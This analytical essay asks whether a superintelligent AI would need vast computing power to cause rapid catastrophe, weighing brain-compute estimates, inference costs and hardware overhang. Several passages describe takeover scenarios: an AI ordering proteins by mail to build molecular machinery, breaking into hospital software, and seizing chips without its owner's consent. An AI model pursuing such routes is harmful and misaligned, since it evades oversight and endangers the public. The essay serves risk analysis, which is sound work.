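# Does a superintelligent AI need vast computing power to cause rapid, large-scale damage?

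## The claim and the terms it uses

Researchers and writers on AI risk disagree about how much computing power a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human, would need to do great harm quickly. Some think that past a certain level of ability, such a system could plan and set off a catastrophe using the kind of computers that universities and companies already own, and could make up for slow or small machines by using many at once. Others reply that developing and running such a system takes an enormous amount of computation, or that damage in the physical world depends on processes that no computer can speed up. No single text makes the whole case for the first view, which is spread across about sixty years of work, beginning with the statistician I. J. Good in the 1960s.

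How much the scarcity of AI chips protects the world depends on the answer. If great harm takes a huge data centre, only a few organisations can cause it, and governments can find them because such a site uses as much electricity as a town and holds chips that only a handful of firms can make. If a rack of ordinary servers is enough, the scarcity of chips won't protect people for long. Rob Wiblin, interviewing the policy researcher Lennart Heim *on the compute governance era and what has to come after*, worried about a middle case in which training methods improve until a home computer can do what once took a supercomputer. Limits on chips would then work for perhaps a decade or two. Heim granted that chips were easy to get at the time and that nobody tracked them.

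### Terms

"Compute" means processing power, and it can refer to a rate or a total. FLOP/s is the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a machine performs each second, and FLOP is the number of such operations in a whole job. An AI chip is a processor that performs many of these operations in parallel. The usual benchmark is the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that was common between 2023 and 2025. It performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s (a thousand trillion) at the low precision that AI work mostly uses, so one H100 running at full speed for a day performs a little under 10^20 FLOP. Analysts measure a mixed collection of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

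Developers first train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, using a very large body of examples, until the model performs well. The result is essentially a file. Inference means running that file to do work, and its owner can do that as often as the hardware allows. Language models read and write in tokens, units of text a little shorter than the average word. A copy is one running instance of a model. Many copies can share one stored model on the same chips, so the second copy takes fewer computing resources than the first.

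Serial speed is how fast a machine can finish a chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Ten thousand chips have ten thousand times the total compute of one chip, but they can't finish such a chain any sooner.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". A system that beats every programmer at code but cannot conduct a negotiation does not qualify. The definition does not specify the hardware. Bostrom's earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, states that a superintelligence might be one digital computer, "an ensemble of networked computers", or even cultured brain tissue.

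### The argument step by step

The case that a superintelligence could do without vast compute has four premises.

1. A mind well beyond human ability can run on hardware that is not exceptional.
2. Past some threshold, what such a mind can achieve depends on its ability more than on its amount of processing.
3. Where one machine is too slow or too small, many machines working in parallel make up the difference.
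4. Small, fast actions can set off large damage.

The conclusion is that a shortage of processing power is no reliable protection.

Someone who accepts this conclusion can still believe that extra compute makes an AI more dangerous, or that a shortage of compute gives people more time, but not that a shortage is enough to keep them safe.

Premises 3 and 4 fit awkwardly with the others. An AI that needs many machines does need vast computing power in total, so premise 3 helps only if the AI could rent, buy or break into those machines before anyone stopped it. If premise 4 is false, and large damage always takes factories, armies or years, the conclusion still stands because a shortage of chips would protect nobody. But people would be safe anyway, because the physical world is slow.

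The answer also depends on the size of the damage. Yudkowsky, whose work is discussed below, means human extinction. Paralysing a country's hospitals for a week would also be a catastrophe, and far easier to cause with modest hardware. Evidence that modest hardware is enough for damage on that scale does not automatically apply to extinction.

### Four quantities in one phrase

People who argue over "vast computing power" often have different quantities in mind, and there are at least four of them.

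One kind of computing power is the compute needed to create the system, including the final training run and the experiments that led up to it. It is measured as a total number of operations (FLOP), and for today's leading models it occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, stressed this requirement when discussing the older forecasts of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, which relied on the date when computers would match the human brain. Having hardware that can run a brain-like system is not enough to obtain one, because somebody must also have the hardware and data to train it.

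Running one copy of a model takes far less compute than training it, and is measured as a rate, in operations per second. That rate depends on the size of the model and the speed its user wants. The chip must also hold the model in memory and read that memory quickly, and this reading speed, called memory bandwidth, is often the limit. Someone who steals or downloads a finished model can run it without the compute that was needed to train it.

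Running many copies takes more hardware, though the amount grows more slowly than the number of copies as long as they share a stored model. What an AI could do with many copies depends on how many chips it could get and whether the task can be divided well enough to keep them all in use.

The last kind of compute is what it takes to carry out the harmful act, which may be close to zero. Sending an email takes very little compute, whatever its consequences. The thinking that went into the email may have taken a great deal, but that counts as compute for running the system.

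A person can therefore consistently believe that building a superintelligence will take the largest data centre on Earth and that, once built, it could do enormous harm from a few rented servers. For the same reason, the size of current training runs does not refute the claim, nor does the low cost of a cyberattack prove it.

### Where the claim comes from

The idea that many machines could work as one dates back at least to Good (1962), who remarked that machines able to communicate could "act as a single machine". He thought they would have an advantage over human committees, which rely on speech, because speech is slow.

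*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), the paper that most later writers cite, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion". He also guessed that once anyone could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, doubling the cost would be enough to build an ultraintelligent one.

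Good expected the first such machine to be extremely expensive, and estimated that simulating a whole brain at ten dollars per artificial neuron might cost a hundred billion dollars. He also expected the machine to be "ultraparallel", because the brain has billions of neurons working together and he did not think computers could make up for that with speed alone, even if they came to pulse a million times faster. But he noted that neurons are unreliable, so the brain may perform many more operations than the job strictly requires, and a machine with dependable parts might need fewer. He thought it "just possible" that parallel working would not be essential. This is an early form of Premise 1, although Good went on to assume a large parallel machine.

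The claim took its present shape in the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk", in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), comes closer than any other text to making the whole argument. He wrote that people tend to think large computers are what makes AI possible, and called this an "extremely questionable assumption". He suggested that researchers need a minimum level of understanding to build AI, and that this minimum falls as their hardware improves. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced human minds through an enormous amount of trial and error, without any understanding.

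Yudkowsky concluded that someone could build a dangerous AI without a large, visible installation. A bomb-maker needs centrifuges to enrich uranium, but computers were already everywhere, even in wristwatches and dishwashers, and what separated people from the risk was "only ... missing knowledge". He did not expect controls on supercomputers to prevent AI, because "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop", though he said he would not spend much effort opposing them. In Horgan's interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he again doubted that any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers.

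Yudkowsky borrowed the idea of a threshold from nuclear physics. Enrico Fermi's group built a pile of uranium and graphite layer by layer in Chicago in 1942. The reaction kept levelling off until each fission led, on average, to 1.0006 further fissions, and from then on it doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky used the example to show that a steady input can produce a sudden change, and suggested that an AI improving itself might cross a similar threshold. The pile shows that such behaviour is possible in nature, but that is no reason to expect it of AI. When he returned to the example in 2013, he said he intended no argument by analogy.

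The best-known illustration of premise 4 is Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic. He thought physics would allow a mind a million times faster than a human one, which could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Such a mind would look for the quickest route to fast machinery. In his sketch, it works out which DNA sequences yield proteins with the functions it wants, emails them to a laboratory that sells synthesis by mail, persuades or pays one person to mix the vials, and uses the resulting proteins as a crude molecular workshop that builds better workshops. He estimated that this would take about a week. Yudkowsky presented this as one imaginable path, and its later steps rest on chemistry that nobody has demonstrated. It is also hard to reconcile with premise 1, since a computer that ran a human-like mind a million times faster than life would not be ordinary.

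In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) supposed that an AI could make large gains without new chip factories, by using its existing computing power better or by using only what it could rent or otherwise obtain quickly. He argued that small, fast gains can compound to exceed large, slow ones. An investment that returns 0.1 per cent every hour grows more than six-thousandfold in a year if the gains are reinvested, compared with a hundredfold for one that pays out only at the end of the year. Rewriting code can produce gains within hours, while a chip factory takes years. Eventually the AI would reach what he called a "threshold of great material capability", at which it could build molecular machinery and then vast computing resources. His claim is that the AI need not wait for new hardware before it begins, though it may well buy or steal server time along the way.

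The same paper gives an informal ranking that is a problem for premise 3. Yudkowsky wrote that the number of minds matters less than their size or speed, which matter less than the quality of their design. He pointed out that no number of chimpanzees can match a human's intellectual output. If he is right, a superintelligence has less need for vast hardware, but many copies of a mediocre AI are a poor substitute for a superintelligence.

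Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from Bostrom's 2014 book. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, he distinguished three forms of superintelligence: speed superintelligence, which does what a human does but faster; collective superintelligence, which combines many smaller intellects; and quality superintelligence, which can do things that humans in practice cannot. He thought each could in time produce the others. He also listed advantages of digital minds, including components ten million times faster than neurons and software that its owner can copy at will. Premise 3 relies on the collective form, which Bostrom said does best on tasks that break into parts.

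### Defenders and critics

Yudkowsky's longest-standing opponent is the economist Robin Hanson. By Yudkowsky's account, which he notes Hanson had not confirmed, Hanson thinks that no single AI would matter much compared with a whole economy of AIs, and that AIs would improve by trading discoveries within that economy. Hanson himself projected that the world economy would double somewhere between once a month and once a year, which is very fast but would leave people some chance to react. Sebastian Benthall has argued that there is a limit to how much an agent can improve its predictions by rewriting itself. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that intelligence leads to power over the world as easily as the argument requires.

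Two writers who both start from the human brain disagree about premise 1. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends it. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he asked what it would take to run an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, assuming somebody already knew how to build it and had spent a few years making it efficient. He gave a 75 per cent probability that a single high-end retail graphics card of the time would be enough, but said he could easily imagine changing his mind. Jacob Cannell doubts that there is so much room for improvement. He argued in *Brain Efficiency* that the prospects for rapid progress depend on how far the brain falls short of the physical limits of computation. If it fell short a millionfold in energy efficiency, hardware could improve roughly a millionfold, but he believes the brain is already close to those limits.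 In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he added that easy gains come early in an engineering field, and that once they run out, designers can improve one thing only by giving up another.

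## How much computing power one highly capable mind needs

The human brain is the only system known to do everything a person can do, so writers testing premise 1 usually start with it. If a computer could match the brain with modest arithmetic and memory, at least one very capable mind would fit on modest hardware. But the brain doesn't do arithmetic on decimal numbers, so the FLOP/s needed to match it must be estimated, and the estimates differ enormously.

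### Counting the brain's operations

The most thorough estimate is in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the study for Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists. His main method was to count the signals that pass between brain cells and estimate how much arithmetic would reproduce the effect of each one.

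Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a neuron to its junctions with other neurons, called synapses, where it makes each receiving neuron a little more or less likely to fire. The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith thought an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals at synapses every second.

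The simplest models of a neuron add the strength of the synapse to a running total when a spike arrives, which takes about one operation. Carlsmith allowed for up to 100 operations in case the real effect is more complicated, which gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He also allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for computing whether each neuron fires. With 10^11 neurons, that gives the same range.

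In a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith listed reasons these numbers might be wrong. They might be too low because learning changes the strength of synapses over time, and nobody knows how much arithmetic that takes. If every neuron also needed as much computation as one very detailed neural-network model of a single neuron, the total would be about 10^21 FLOP/s. The numbers might be too high because neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's work, and because evolution had to build the brain from slow cells, with little energy, and without ever restarting the design. Carlsmith found the reasons for a lower number more convincing.

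Carlsmith also scaled up estimates for the retina to the whole brain. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec had estimated that the retina does the equivalent of 10^9 calculations a second, which scales up to between 10^12 and 10^15 for the brain. Neural networks that predict the output of the retina's cells use far more arithmetic, and scaling up from those gives 10^16 to 10^20. The scaling factor alone could be anything from a thousand to a million, depending on whether one compares weight, energy use or numbers of cells, so Carlsmith gave these results little weight. Physics also sets a rough upper limit on the brain's computation, because erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat and the brain gives off very little.

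Joe Carlsmith concluded in a 2020 report that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do anything the brain does, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. A single H100 chip performs about 10^15 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith compared his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge to estimate how many a new one needs. The count shows that a certain number is enough, but a better bridge might need far fewer. He also left memory out of his estimates, though he warned that it is often the real obstacle. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, for example, reported that he couldn't store the 10,000 terabytes of synapse strengths in his brain simulation and had to regenerate all the wiring at every step.

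### Byrnes's graphics card

Steven Byrnes lowered Carlsmith's count. He thought 10^14 synapses much more likely than 10^15, because the larger number seemed to come from rounding up several times, and he preferred the lower firing rate. These choices gave at most 10^14 spike arrivals a second. He also accepted one operation per arrival. In one model he found plausible, a neuron's branches do little more than simple logic, responding if one group of inputs arrives together or if another group does.

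Byrnes then argued that simulating the brain's cells would be a wasteful way to reproduce its abilities. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate a pocket calculator transistor by transistor and use that to multiply them, which is at least thousands of times slower. He guessed that an engineer who understood how the brain learns, and wrote that method directly for a chip, could cut the computing power needed by a factor of perhaps 100, though he said he had no justification for the number. Even without that saving, his estimate tops out at 10^14 FLOP/s, slightly more than the roughly 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s of an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card from 2022.

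The weak point is the assumption of one operation per arrival. David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith interviewed, estimated that the brain needs around 10^17 FLOP/s, about a thousand times more, because he thinks slow chemical processes inside each part of a neuron matter for learning. He would accept a much lower figure for a system that only runs and never learns. This lower figure doesn't help Byrnes much, since Byrnes thinks a truly general AI must keep learning while it works.

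Byrnes estimated how much memory such a mind needs by comparing the brain with language models. He supposed that about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores the kind of knowledge language models have, such as vocabulary, facts and gossip. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, might compress to 100 gigabytes, and he guessed that it held a hundred times more of that knowledge than any one person. On those guesses, a tenth of the cortex stores about 1 gigabyte and the whole cortex about 10. As a check, he calculated that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 gigabytes, which he thought was, if anything, too much. An RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, so it could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

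Byrnes published corrections in June 2024 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly knew at least 9,000 books nearly word for word. The text of those books alone would take about 3 gigabytes even when well compressed. Byrnes raised his limit on a mind's knowledge to 100 gigabytes. He also conceded that he had confused the useful knowledge in a brain with the storage the brain needs to learn, which may be far larger because a learner has to keep track of many possible explanations that mostly turn out to be false. He said that he had left enough slack in his original estimate and stood by his odds. At the new limit, though, a mind's knowledge would no longer fit in the 24 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090.

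The 75 per cent odds for a single gaming PC apply about three years after the method becomes widely known. Byrnes gave 85 per cent to a looser claim, that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run such a mind at a fifth of human speed or better. Forecasters on the site Metaculus expected far higher requirements. When he wrote, the median forecast from 108 people was that an AI on a par with humans would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after the first one appeared. Byrnes suggested that part of the gap came from the definition. An enormous language model might pass the site's test by brute force, while he was asking about a mind that could do original science like von Neumann, which he thought would take new ideas.

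### The home computer

Yudkowsky has gone much further, saying that a superintelligence "can probably do human-equivalent human-speed general intelligence on a 286", a chip Intel introduced in 1982, perhaps with worse fine motor control, "or maybe not, I don't know". He was replying in an online discussion to Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, who had asked how much people could get out of existing hardware through better algorithms alone and pointed to OpenAI's finding of a 44-fold gain in seven years. Yudkowsky wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity "asymptoted out at AGI on a home computer from ...", AGI being artificial general intelligence, but he didn't know whether getting close to that would take a hundred years or a thousand.

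Yudkowsky was guessing at the limits of design, and he did not say that anyone would run a human-level AI on old machines soon. Even as a limit, his guess is extreme, because a 286 executes something like a million simple instructions a second, about a billionth of Carlsmith's middle estimate. Decades of work on computer chess have produced a much smaller gain, with software that could have won the 1995 world championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power.

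Byrnes, who is on Yudkowsky's side of the larger argument, doubted the claim about the 286. The chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, and he suspected that a mind needs more stored knowledge than that to get by in a complicated world. He also thought another critic was plausibly right that processing every pixel of live video would take more steps per second than the chip can perform. But he didn't think the question was worth settling, because if a 2022 gaming card is enough, the hardware for a human-level AI is already in people's homes, whether or not a 1995 computer would also do.

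*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* quotes Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting so much room for improvement. He thinks evolution has poorly optimized the abilities it produced only recently, and that the brain uses about half a million times the energy that thermodynamics requires. He also expects a chip to do some work with far fewer resources than the brain needs, because a chip can perform a billion sequential steps per second and neurons only about 100.

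Cannell answered the energy argument by calculating that if the brain performs 10^14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, a millionfold improvement would leave about one electronvolt for each operation. He thinks that is too little for any ordinary computer to work reliably. Reaching that efficiency would take exotic machines that are larger, slower or more fragile. The calculation is a good reply to the claim that someone could build a brain running on a millionth of the power, but a weaker one to the claim that an AI could run on a home computer, which can draw more power than a brain does. Byrnes calculated that even a chip using a thousand times as much power as the brain would cost only about two dollars an hour in electricity.

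### Cannell on memory

Cannell raised a more damaging objection to the gaming card directly with Byrnes. He accepted the count of roughly 10^14 synaptic events a second but argued that graphics chips are very bad at performing them.

An AI chip reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies dense matrices, which are large grids of numbers where every entry is used in the calculation. The brain's wiring is sparse, because each neuron connects to only a small share of the neurons around it. To run that wiring on a dense-matrix chip, a programmer has to fill in the missing connections with zeros, and the chip takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Cannell thought the filled-in grid would have at least ten times as many entries as there are synapses, and that the chip would have to process all of it about 100 times a second. That makes 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's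 figure. In his published reply to Yudkowsky, Cannell used a conversion that gives a lower figure, perhaps 10^16 FLOP/s.

A chip's speed also depends on how fast it can fetch numbers from memory. A brain stores information and computes with it in the same place, the synapse, while a chip has to move numbers from separate memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. A top chip of 2022 could perform up to 10^15 low-precision operations a second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes. If the chip uses each number once and then discards it, the arithmetic circuits spend nearly all their time waiting. A model with 10^14 synaptic events a second needs to read about 10^14 bytes a second, so Cannell concluded that running it would take about 100 RTX 4090s, however fast their arithmetic.

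A brain-sized model also has to fit in memory. Cannell put the brain's storage at about 10 terabytes, a hundred times what a high-end chip of the time could hold. In *Brain Efficiency* he had estimated that a chip had less than a thousandth of the memory required, so just storing one brain-sized model would take about a thousand chips. Those chips can do far more arithmetic than one mind can use. They can use the extra capacity only if each stored number, once fetched, serves many minds at once, so the owner would run about a thousand copies of the model, each thinking about something different. Each mind would then use the equivalent of one chip and about a kilowatt of power, but only when all the copies run together. A larger cluster would mostly add copies without making any one of them think faster.

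Byrnes argued in his defence that the brain's knowledge would compress to a much smaller size. Cannell replied that the most compact way to store something is rarely the fastest to use. For example, a small neural network can store a three-dimensional scene, but a computer has to run the entire network to find the colour of a single point. A large, mostly empty lookup table takes up more memory but finds the colour in a few steps. On this view, the brain has so many synapses because the extra storage reduces the computation it needs to think.

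Byrnes replied with a comparison to GPT-3, which uses about 3 × 10^11 operations for one forward and one backward pass. If a tenth of the cortex does similar work at his estimated rate, and a thought lasts about 0.3 seconds, the brain uses 3 × 10^12 operations per thought, ten times as many. Byrnes considers GPT-3 the more compact of the two, so if Cannell were right, it should need more operations than the brain. Byrnes offered this only as a rough comparison, and it depends on treating a pass through GPT-3 as something like a thought.

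He also questioned whether a program would need anything like a synapse. A cluster of 100 neurons in the cortex might do a job that a programmer could write as a single unit. The brain represents an idea by the firing of a scattered group of cells, but a computer could just give the idea a serial number. He also didn't think a mind has to read all its memory all the time. People often fail to recall something until a friend reminds them, which suggests that they aren't using most of what they know at any moment.

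These estimates depend on how much a brain stores, and Cannell and Byrnes disagree about that. Cannell multiplied about 2 × 10^14 synapses by five bits each and got 10^15 bits. He noticed that a person's senses take in about the same amount over a lifetime, and thought this was probably no coincidence. Byrnes started at 10^11 bits, ten thousand times less, and later corrected this to 10^12. He thinks the brain needs many synapses for every fact it stores because it uses the same fact in many calculations at once. Neither has a measurement that settles the question. Byrnes acknowledged that he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, for example if he had misunderstood memory and an AI really would need 10 to 100 terabytes.

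If Cannell is right, running a human-level mind takes a thousand chips, which is far beyond a gaming PC but tiny by the standards of the industry. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. Cannell estimated that renting every flagship chip in the world, somewhat under a million of them, would have cost a little over a million dollars an hour, so a thousand would have cost a little over a thousand dollars an hour. The two men disagree about whether an individual could run a human-level mind at home, but both their estimates imply that an ordinary company could run one if it had the software.

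### What existing models need

Large language models allow a check on these estimates, because engineers understand how such a model uses a chip much better than how a brain works. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, uses between 50 and 300 billion of its parameters, the stored numbers that make up a model, to produce each token. At two operations per parameter, that is 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Generating 100 tokens a second, which is faster than anybody reads, would take between 10^13 and 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 1 to 6 per cent of what one H100 can do.

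This falls below Byrnes's allowance for a human mind and far below Carlsmith's middle estimate. A fairer comparison would match the model's pace to a person's. Epoch AI noted that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. Keeping up with the person would then take roughly 3 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and only the upper end of that range exceeds what a gaming card can do. These figures show that a machine can do a good deal of skilled intellectual work with less computing power than most estimates for the brain, but they don't show what a complete human-level mind would need, because GPT-5 couldn't do everything a person can.

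The model must also fit in memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in 4 bits (half a byte), which is about as coarse as engineers can usually go without spoiling the results. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least seven of them, before allowing any room for the text it is working on. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, but which parameters they use changes from token to token, so all of them have to be quickly accessible.

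The chips must also read the parameters from memory fast enough. At half a byte each, the 50 to 300 billion active parameters amount to 25 to 150 gigabytes for every token, or 2.5 to 15 terabytes a second at 100 tokens a second. An H100 reads a little over 3 terabytes a second, so seven read about 23. One user would therefore take up between a tenth and two-thirds of the chips' capacity to read memory, but less than 1 per cent of their capacity to do arithmetic. This is Cannell's bottleneck, and companies get round it as he described, by serving many users each time the chips read the parameters. Someone running a single copy can't do that.

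The minimum number of chips needed for a single copy therefore depends on how much memory each chip has. According to Epoch AI, the H200, the H100's successor, has 76 per cent more memory, so four of them would hold the same model. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an *Inference Performance Index* that rates chips on memory and the links between them as well as on FLOP/s. Using the index, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6-fold.

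The trillion-parameter model is five times the size of Byrnes's corrected limit for the brain and a twentieth of Cannell's 10-terabyte estimate. Seven data-centre chips fit in one server. Most people couldn't afford such a server, but a small firm could buy one or rent one by the hour.

### How fast the requirement falls

Measurements of how much computing power a given capability needs soon go out of date. In *The plunging price of thought* (Epoch AI, September 2026), Luke Emberson and David Roodman tracked the cost of reaching a fixed score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. They found no period in which the cost of electricity, computing, batteries or DNA sequencing had fallen as fast. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost less than $6 in two years.

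Earlier estimates vary with the test and the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year. It also cites a study that found the price fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on a harder set.

Better chips explain a small part of this. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times more performance per dollar than the P100 from 2016, an improvement of roughly 1.5 times a year. Most of the rest must come from better algorithms, smaller models that do the work of larger ones, and competition on price.

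Prices are an imperfect guide to premise 1, however, because they reflect what a company charges when it spreads its chips over thousands of users. Someone running one copy in secret gets none of that saving and still has to hold the whole model in memory. A better guide for that case is how long it takes for a model that fits on one consumer graphics card to match the best model in the world. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, this lag was a year or less on several measures, including tests of scientific knowledge and people's votes between rival chatbots. That is the most recent measurement, and leading models have improved a great deal since, so the lag may have changed. If it hasn't, anyone with a good gaming PC can now run a model about as capable, on those tests, as the best models of late 2025.

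All of these trends describe levels of performance that some developer had already reached, usually on a very large cluster. Developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, so the larger models have to exist first. Matching last year's performance now takes less computing power, but we can't infer from this how much it will take to reach a level that no system has reached, or whether a system at that level will ever fit on a small machine. Tests also measure some abilities better than others. A small model can match a large one on exam questions and still fail at a task that takes days.

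Whether a mind well beyond human ability has to be large is an open question, and studying brains can't settle it, since no brain has such abilities. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that size may matter less than people think. Playing chess far better than any human takes a computation much smaller than an insect's brain, and he found it conceivable that a mind no more sophisticated than a crow's, but designed for science and engineering, would beat humans at both. Cannell draws the opposite lesson from board games. He argues that Go is so simple that a small network can learn nearly all there is to know about it, so a larger one gains almost nothing. The real world is vastly more complicated, and he sees no limit to the benefit of a larger network there. Language models have generally become more capable as developers made them larger, which supports Cannell's view, though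 models of a given size have also improved greatly.

A superintelligence that needed a hundred times the memory of the trillion-parameter model would occupy more than 600 H100s, which a large company could easily obtain but a hobbyist could not. If the cost then fell 13-fold a year, it would drop a hundredfold in under two years, and a small firm could afford to run one. But nobody knows whether a trend measured on existing systems would apply to this one, and a later fall in cost could not make the first version any cheaper. Byrnes's estimate has the same limit, because he assumes three years of improvement, during which the only copies might run on machines that few organisations own.

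## The capability threshold and whether it can be crossed on fixed hardware

According to Premise 2, once an AI passes some threshold of ability, what it can achieve depends more on that ability than on its computing power. Writers have used "threshold" to mean very different levels of ability, and the premise is more plausible for some of these levels than for others.

Good's threshold is the point at which a machine designs machines better than people do. Such a machine might do no harm itself, but it could build a successor that did. Bostrom was more concerned with the end of that process, which he called a decisive strategic advantage: a technological lead big enough for an AI to take control of the world. Kaj Sotala, an AI safety researcher, set a lower bar in his 2018 chapter "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk". He pointed out that an AI could cause a catastrophe without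 being able to rule the world afterwards. Bostrom listed abilities that would speed an AI's rise, including hacking, social manipulation and technology research (Benthall 2015, *Don't Fear the Reaper*). An AI would probably need several of these to take over the world, but on Sotala's view one crucial ability might be enough to do great damage.

Sotala's threshold matters most for rapid, large-scale damage, and it may be much lower than the other two. An AI can be poor at AI research and still be very good at breaking into computers. So evidence that current models fall short of Good's threshold doesn't show that they fall short of Sotala's.

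Any capability threshold of this kind depends on the defenders as well as the AI. An AI that can find a flaw in every hospital's software could do enormous damage if nobody else had found the flaws, but very little if the hospitals had run the same model a month earlier and fixed them. This is a problem for premise 2, because defenders can use computing power to protect themselves. A company with a million chips can run a slightly weaker AI over all of its own code many times, while an attacker with one rack of servers may get through only part of it. The attacker's AI has to be good enough to make up for the difference, and it might be if AI speeds up AI research. In that case, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a lead of a few months will translate into a much larger gap in ability than it does now.

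### Ability against processing power

The usual evidence for premise 2 is the comparison between chimpanzees and people. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet people have been to the Moon and now control whether chimpanzees survive in the wild. A threefold difference in processing seems far too small to explain this gap. Size alone can't explain it, because an elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's. Yudkowsky attributes much of the difference to better design.

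The comparison between humans and chimpanzees has two weaknesses as evidence for a capability threshold. First, people have had brains of roughly today's size for about 200,000 years, and for nearly all of that time they lived in small bands of foragers. Most of their power over the world came later, as larger populations shared and wrote down more knowledge. That gain came from many brains working together for a long time, which is a form of processing power. Second, Christiano has objected that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to use technology, so their failure at it is little evidence of what a brain of that size could do if designed for the purpose. However, an AI doesn't have to repeat the 200,000 years, because its training data already contain much of what people have written down. And if brain size did make the difference, a brain only three times as large was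 enough, which is not a vast increase.

Yudkowsky's essay "That Alien Message" (2008) is a thought experiment about how much a very intelligent mind can learn from very little. In a world where the average person has an IQ of 140, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern, and a new pattern arrives about every ten years. People work out that they live in a simulation and that the patterns are images of the world outside. They deduce that world's physics from a handful of images and learn enough to act on the outside world before their makers notice. Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple would consider general relativity as a possible hypothesis by the third frame.

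The story makes a good case that a few images contain more information than people normally extract from them. But it supports premise 2 poorly, because its characters do so much thinking about each image. If a billion people work on one for ten years, and each brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's middle estimate, they use about 3 × 10^32 FLOP, which would take a million H100s around ten thousand years. Yudkowsky also doesn't say what machine could reason perfectly, as his apple-watcher does.

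### Hardware overhang

Suppose that companies spend ten years building data centres to run inefficient AI, and then someone finds a method that needs a hundredth of the computing power. The new system's owners could run a hundred times as many copies as before, or a much larger model, as soon as the software was written, without any new chips. This situation, in which far more hardware exists than a newly found algorithm needs, is called a hardware overhang. The longer the algorithm takes to arrive, the larger the overhang will be.

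There is no stock of idle chips today. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, and that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in three months, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. An overhang is still possible, because the owners of the chips running today's models could switch them to a better model at any time. Using the figures in the previous section, OpenAI's 1.1 million H100-equivalents could hold about 150,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model, each able to work on many tasks at once.

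Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, expect an overhang of this kind. They argue that soon after an AI can do all of an AI researcher's job, its owners will be able to run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The shortage of chips matters much more to someone without a data centre. A small group, or an AI acting without its owner's consent, would have to outbid paying customers for chips or break into machines already in use.

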